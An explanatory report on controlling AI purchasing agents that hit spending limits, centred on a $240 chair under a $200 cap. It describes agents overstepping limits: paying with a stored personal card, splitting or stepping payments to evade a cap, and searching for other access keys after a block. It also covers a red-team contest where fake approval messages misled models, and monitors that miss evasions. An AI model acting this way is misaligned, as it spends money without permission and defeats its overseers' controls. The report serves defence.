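The company can put checking software between the agent and all its means of payment. The agent then holds no card details itself. For the chair, a payment would go like this:

1. The agent asks the software to pay the furniture shop $240 for the chair.
2. The software compares the card, the amount and the seller with the company's rules.
3. If the request passes, the software supplies the card details. If it fails, the software refuses, and the details stay where they are.

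This works only if the agent has no other way to pay, such as a personal card stored in the browser. The company therefore has to give the agent a browser without stored cards or keep the agent from using them.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents software that can hide a card from an agent. The software attaches each permission to a resource, such as a credit card, so the same permission applies whether the agent uses a web page or a programming interface. In one demonstration, the user let the agent book a particular flight, but the software still blocked its attempt to read a credit card from the user's wallet. In a browser, the software covers forbidden parts of the page before the agent sees them.

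The design has two weaknesses for purchases. Parts of a page that match no rule stay visible, so the software would hide nothing on a shop's site that nobody has mapped. It also can't yet express a condition such as "checkout under $200" unless a developer defines it as a separate resource. It could hide the employee's card, but the company would need something else to enforce the cap.

#### Limits that add up

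Several spending policies can together allow more than the company intended. Under *AESP*, a proposed payment protocol for agents, an agent with several policies may make a payment if any one of them allows it. *AESP* (2026) presents this as a deliberate choice, and it suits separate limits for separate sellers. But if a company has an everyday policy of $200 and an emergency policy of $500, the $240 chair passes under the emergency policy unless its conditions exclude furniture. To set an overall ceiling, the company needs a rule that every payment must satisfy.

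Agents working at the same time can also exceed a shared budget. If $300 remains for the month and two agents each request $180 at the same moment, each request fits the budget on its own, but together they total $360. *AESP* prevents this by checking and reserving the amount in one step, before it handles any other request.

A similar problem arises when an agent hands part of its work to another agent. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that deducts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, so that the two can't spend the same money. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a handover could increase the first agent's budget. The developers fixed this in the next version, but the error shows that a company has to test the checking software as well as the agent.

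### Counting attempts by purchase

The card networks' counts restart when an agent changes cards or shops, so the company's software should count payment attempts for each purchase. When the employee asks for a chair, the software opens a record and logs every attempt to pay for that chair, whatever the card, shop or amount.

The software should open such a record only when the principal makes a request. If the agent could open one itself, it could respond to a refusal by opening a second record for "another chair".

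*Agentic Commerce Bench* uses a similar identifier for each thing an agent intends to buy. Without it, paying twice for one item can look the same as buying two, because the amount, service and timing can all match. A count also shouldn't depend on browsing sessions, because only 0.47% of payments in the real data behind the benchmark carried a session identifier, while all of them identified the agent.

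A count on the payment record also survives if the agent restarts and forgets what it has tried. BitGN (2026), which runs tests for agents, published a log from a simulated shop that stores card-verification attempts this way, with at most four attempts and 50 minutes between them. When the user reported trouble with a verification, the agent read the record, found that the payment had already succeeded, changed nothing and explained why. This is only one run, but an agent relying on the user's message alone might have started an unnecessary verification.

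The record should hold the total amount as well as the number of attempts. Two payments of $120 then appear as $240 for one chair, which is over the limit. If the software counts only completed payments, it will approve the first $120 and refuse the second, leaving the chair half paid for. The software should compare the full price of the order with the limit before releasing any money.

### A freeze until the principal answers

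After a refusal, the software can freeze the purchase, blocking every further payment on that record until an authorised person responds. A freeze is appropriate when the refusal came from a limit, a prohibition or suspected fraud, or when nobody knows the reason. A lost connection doesn't need a freeze, because the software can safely resend the request with the same idempotency key.

The agent can keep working on a frozen purchase as long as it doesn't spend money on it. It can save the basket, look for cheaper chairs and write to the employee. It can also buy printer paper for someone else, because that purchase has its own record. If the issuer suspects fraud, the company should freeze the card too.

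The table shows how each control would handle the agent's possible next moves after the issuer declines a $240 payment. It assumes that the check evaluates each payment separately and that the record allows two attempts in total.

| Next move | Card's cap alone | Check on every payment tool | Record for the purchase | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment again | Refuses | Refuses | Allows one more attempt | Refuses |
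| $240 on the personal card | Has no effect | Refuses, because the company hasn't approved the card | Allows one attempt, unless it also holds the limit | Refuses |
| $120 twice | Approves both | Approves both | Refuses, because the total is $240 | Refuses |
| $220, $210, then $199 | Approves $199 | Approves $199 | Stops the agent after $220 | Refuses all three |
| A $180 chair | Approves | Approves | Approves | Refuses until someone agrees |

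Only the freeze stops every move the company would object to, but it also blocks the $180 chair, which the agent is usually allowed to buy. The company can avoid this by approving some alternatives in advance.

The software should let the employee lift the freeze for payments up to $200 and leave anything above that to finance.

### How well enforcement worked in a test

Uchibeke's *APort Vault*, from September 2026, is the largest published test of a check on payments. In a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, people tried to talk an agent at a simulated bank into sending money to recipients its rules didn't allow. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks against 14 models. In half of the planned runs, software checked each transfer against the rules before it went through.

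Three of the test's five levels allowed some recipients and excluded others. At those levels, models without the check sent money to an excluded recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18%. Models with the check did so in none of 69,297 runs. Of those 69,297 runs, 25,370 included a successful payment, so the check was not blocking everything.

In 111 of the 140 runs where the attack worked, the attacker used the same method, a fake message saying that the bank's verification tool had approved the recipient. It worked on seven models. The check was unaffected because it compared the actual recipient with the list and didn't read the conversation. Similarly, a web page claiming that finance has approved the $240 chair could mislead an agent, but it couldn't mislead software that looks up approvals in the company's own records.

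#### What the zero covers

Uchibeke counted payments to the wrong recipient, not payments of the wrong amount, so the count of zero doesn't show that the check would enforce a $200 cap equally well. Of the software's 187 refusals at these levels, 13 were for transfers that exceeded a limit. The check would probably enforce a cap just as well, since comparing two amounts is no harder than looking up a name on a list, but the test provides little direct evidence of this.

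The agents also had only one tool for sending money, so the test couldn't show what happens when an agent has a second card. Uchibeke acknowledges that such a check fails if an agent can bypass it or if the rules are wrong. In the chair purchase, the agent could bypass the check by using the personal card in the browser.

Five of the 14 models never paid an excluded recipient even without the check, so a company using one of them might wonder whether it needs the check. Uchibeke replies that a clean record against one set of attacks doesn't predict how a model will do against the next. That is reasonable, though Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check and has an interest in the conclusion. Uchibeke released the data so that others can test it. Since every request in the test came from an attack, the data can't show how often the check would block a legitimate purchase.

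#### Repeated attempts after a refusal

The 9,385 refused requests in 4,960 runs, about 1.9 per run, came from the test's highest level, where the agents had no right to make any payment. Uchibeke confirms that models often called the payment tool again after a refusal. But they were instructed to try, so the figure is weak evidence of how persistent they would be on their own.

The three levels with permitted recipients are more informative. At those levels the software refused 187 requests in 172 runs, about 1.1 per run, so most agents that met a refusal met only one. In 15 of those runs the agent also made a successful payment. The study doesn't report whether the payment came before or after the refusal, so we can't tell how many agents found another way to pay.

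### What detection can add

A company can also look for suspicious patterns in payments that break no single rule. *Agentic Commerce Bench*, from September 2026, measures how well software recognises such patterns. Its traffic is artificial, but the researchers modelled it on prices from 1,647 real service operations and on 1,068 real payments. Only six agents made those payments, and one agent made 81.6% of them.

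The researchers set the software to flag at most 10% of honest sessions for review, and it flagged 6.5%. These are its results for behaviour that resembles the agent's possible responses to the cap:

| Behaviour | Sessions tested | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Paying more than the limit | 29 | 0.90 |
| Raising the amount step by step | 26 | 0.89 |
| Splitting a payment | 30 | 0.53 |
| Making payments in quick succession | 37 | 0.11 |
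| Rotating between payees | 27 | 0.00 |

With about 30 sessions for each behaviour, the margin of error is up to 19 percentage points either way. The true rate for splitting could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters, but the gap between splitting and rotating payees is too large to be chance.

The software missed a tenth of the payments over the limit because it judged them against each agent's usual spending. A company that knows its own limit can catch every one by comparing each payment with that limit. To catch split payments, it should also compare the total for each purchase with the limit. Detection software is more useful where nobody has written a rule, but it can fail completely there, as it did when it caught no cases of rotating payees.

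Software can also scan what an agent writes about its plans. When the researchers tested the sentence "I'll split this into three payments to stay under the per-transaction limit," a widely used security scanner gave it a risk score of zero, while a language model acting as a judge gave it 0.95. In a larger test, the judge caught 53% of sessions in which agents planned to evade a rule and wrongly flagged 13.3% of honest sessions. Both researchers work for Gordon AI, which makes the detection software, though they published its failures as well as its successes.

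#### Payments made twice

The benchmark also includes losses that involve no fraud at all. In its traffic, 20.3% of payments fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries pay twice because the agent doesn't reuse the idempotency key. Out of 1,000 payments, 203 fail, about 142 of those lead to a retry, and about 92 end up paid twice:

**0.203 × 0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 0.092, or 9.2%**

The researchers describe only the failure rate as measured. They say their code records a source for every figure, but the paper gives none for the other two rates. The 9.2% is therefore best read as an assumption of the simulation, not as the real share of agent payments made twice.

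Double payments are easy to find once the software has linked each payment to its purchase. The detectors flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent had accidentally paid twice. Preventing the second payment would be better still, and the checking software can do this by storing the idempotency key on the purchase record and attaching it to every retry.

### When "find another way" is good advice

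Once the software has refused a payment, the agent needs to know what to do next. *AC4A* offers four settings:

- **Ask:** The agent asks the user for the missing permission.
- **Skip:** The agent suggests a way to avoid the forbidden resource, or asks how to proceed.
- **Infer:** The software drafts the permission that the agent would need and waits for the user to approve it.
- **YOLO:** The software grants the permission itself, and the agent tries again.

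For the chair, Ask is the safest choice. Infer could save finance some work by drafting an exception for $240. Skip works if the agent suggests a cheaper chair, but not if it suggests another card. Under YOLO, the company's limit would only briefly delay the purchase. Sharma and Grossman describe YOLO as insecure and suitable only for experiments or cases where a later audit is enough. They don't compare how well the four settings work in practice.

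Programming agents usually get more freedom. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that after a block, the agent is told to find a safer path and not to try to get around it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and turns to a human. If no human is available, it ends the process.

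OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar system for Codex, the company's programming agent. The system forbids the agent to pursue the same outcome by a workaround and allows only a "materially safer alternative". It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

#### A bad method or an unwanted result

Looking for another way makes sense when the problem is the method. If a programmer asks an agent to clean up old files and the software blocks a command that would delete too much, the agent can safely finish the cleanup by deleting a smaller set.

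A spending limit rules out the $240 payment itself, so making it with another card is no safer. The agent may look for another way to meet the need, such as a cheaper chair, but it may not look for another way to make the refused payment.

The companies that make programming agents have seen them confuse the two. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent whose access key had failed searched the computer for other keys instead of asking for permission. Those keys might have belonged to a different task, just as the card saved in the browser is the employee's personal card. Auto mode now blocks such searches.

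Allowing three refusals before a person steps in is also too many for a spending limit, because three attempts can be enough to find a cap that is a round figure. OpenAI's count of consecutive refusals resets after anything other than a refusal, so an agent that alternates refused and approved requests can continue for longer. When a refusal is known to come from a spending limit, payments for that purchase should stop after the first one.

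A model that reviews actions can also misread what the user has allowed. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request such as "Get me this chair" could cause the same mistake. Software that compares $240 with $200 doesn't have to interpret the request.

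### What it costs to ask

Asking a person about a very small payment isn't worth that person's time. *Agentic Commerce Bench* assumes that a human review costs $1, which is 143 times the median payment of $0.007 in its underlying data. Even at ten cents per review, the paper calculates that running its detection system would cost 1.3 times the value of the payments it protects.

The system's cost falls quickly relative to the money it protects as payments get larger. At $1 per review, the system breaks even when the median payment is around $0.05. When the median payment is $0.50, it costs about 30% of the money it protects.

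A company can do a similar calculation for a single question to the principal. Asking pays off when

**p × L > c**

where *p* is the probability that the principal doesn't want the payment, *L* is the loss if it goes through anyway, and *c* is the cost of asking. If the whole payment would be lost, the break-even probability is *c* divided by the price:

| Payment | If asking costs $1 | If asking costs $11, including $10 for the delay |
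|---|---|---|
| $0.007 | Never worth asking | Never worth asking |
| $1 | 100% | Never worth asking |
| $20 | 5% | 55% |
| $240 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| $5,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

For an ordinary $240 purchase the employee has requested, the probability may well be below the break-even point of 4.6%, so the agent can go ahead without asking. A refusal raises the probability sharply. Even if five in six refusals were mistakes, it would be about 17%, well above break-even. It is higher still if the agent knows that a spending control caused the refusal.

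The calculation overstates the loss if the shop takes the chair back. With free returns, the company may lose only the $30 it costs to ship the chair, which raises the break-even probability to 3.3% at $1 per question and 37% at $11. But the calculation also leaves out the harm done when an agent spends an employee's private money without permission, which a refund doesn't fully repair.

For payments of less than a cent, a company can ask about many at once. A thousand payments of $0.007 come to $7, so a $1 review of the batch is worthwhile if there is more than a 14% chance that the money is being wasted. *Agentic Commerce Bench* reaches a similar conclusion, that a person should review the agent once enough evidence has built up rather than review each payment. Software can do routine checks between reviews. In the wallet experiment by Chen and colleagues, repeat charges and charges above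 the seller's listed price accounted for 112 of 141 successful scams, and an agent's software can catch both by checking receipts and price lists.

### People who approve without reading

A permission request protects the company only if somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they receive. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

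In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with one for an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

These numbers come from a company explaining why it was replacing human approval with its own software. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and someone who has to pay for a chair may look more closely. Still, the drop over a session is plausible and would probably affect a finance team that received dozens of requests a day.

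If a reader notices only a fraction *q* of the unwanted payments, asking is worthwhile only when *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*. At $1 per question and the testers' *q* of 13.6%, the break-even probability rises from 0.4% to 3.1% for a $240 payment and from 5% to 37% for a $20 payment. Inattention therefore makes most questions about small purchases pointless, but asking about an expensive purchase after a refusal is still worthwhile.

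The kind of question people receive also matters. Anthropic reports that the same users who approve nearly every permission request reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan gives them something to disagree with. An employee may think more about a message that offers a $180 chair, an exception or a cancellation than about "Allow this payment?", because they have to choose.

Asking only after a refusal also keeps the number of questions low. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, agents took 10,000 actions. The review system examined 720 of them and refused seven. The agents then found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in three. Purchasing agents may be refused more often than programming agents, but a company whose agents ask many times a day should probably check whether its limits are too low.

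### Fallbacks approved in advance

A company can answer the most predictable questions before they arise. For the agent with the company card, it might approve these fallbacks:

- If the requested chair exceeds the limit, the agent may buy one from the company's approved list for $200 or less.
- If the first card has expired or its issuer has an outage, the agent may use the second company card, under the same limit for the whole purchase.
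- If an employee needs to travel the same day and nobody answers within 15 minutes, the agent may exceed the limit by up to $50 and must report it immediately.

The checking software should enforce these rules, so that the agent can't treat a refusal over the price as "an outage". *Beyond OAuth* (2026) shows how software can tie a payment to the conditions of a task. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy the cheapest item if it is within budget, and otherwise to do nothing. The task doesn't state the amount to be paid, so the software has to use information from the shop to decide whether the payment service may send the money.

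Fallbacks can also weaken a limit if they stay in force too long. Sharma and Grossman warn that permissions in *AC4A* last until someone removes them, so an agent could later use one for a different purpose. OpenAI avoids this in Codex by limiting a user's override of a refusal to one exact action and one further attempt. An exception for the $240 chair should likewise name the chair, the shop and the highest total price, and expire after one successful payment. The agent shouldn't be able to create or extend exceptions itself.

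When a refusal fits no fallback and nobody answers, the freeze should remain in place, and the software should remind the employee and eventually cancel the request. The employee may miss a good offer on a chair, but the company can buy another chair next week.

### The report to the principal

The agent should write to the principal as soon as the freeze begins. The message has to state what the agent tried, what the issuer refused, what the agent did not do, and what decision the agent needs. If the agent doesn't know why the issuer refused, it should say so and not guess.

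The amounts, times and cards in the agent's report should come from the purchase record, not from the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues compared agents' expense reports with the payments that had gone through. Ten of the 175 failed runs failed mainly because the report was wrong. That is only about 1% of all 960 runs, but these errors are easy to avoid if software fills in the figures and the agent adds the explanation.

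A report of a declined card is more useful if it also states what the agent did not do, because an employee who hears that a card failed may wonder whether the agent has already charged another one. The record can rule this out only for payment methods that the software controls. If the agent can still use a card stored in the employee's browser, the employee would have to check that card's statement too.

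For the $240 chair, the report to the employee could read:

| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| What the agent tried | On Tuesday at 10:14, the agent tried to pay $240.00 for the office chair you chose, using the company card. It made one attempt. |
| What the issuer refused | The issuer refused the payment because the company limits this card to $200.00 per payment. The reference is R-2407. You have no order with the shop, and the company has paid nothing. |
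| What the agent did not do | The agent did not try again, use your personal card, divide the payment or order from another shop. The chair is still in the basket. |
| What you need to decide | Choose one: buy a similar chair for $180.00 from the same shop, ask finance to approve $240.00 for this chair, or cancel. You can approve the cheaper chair yourself, but only finance can approve the other. The agent will make no payment for a chair until it has an answer. |
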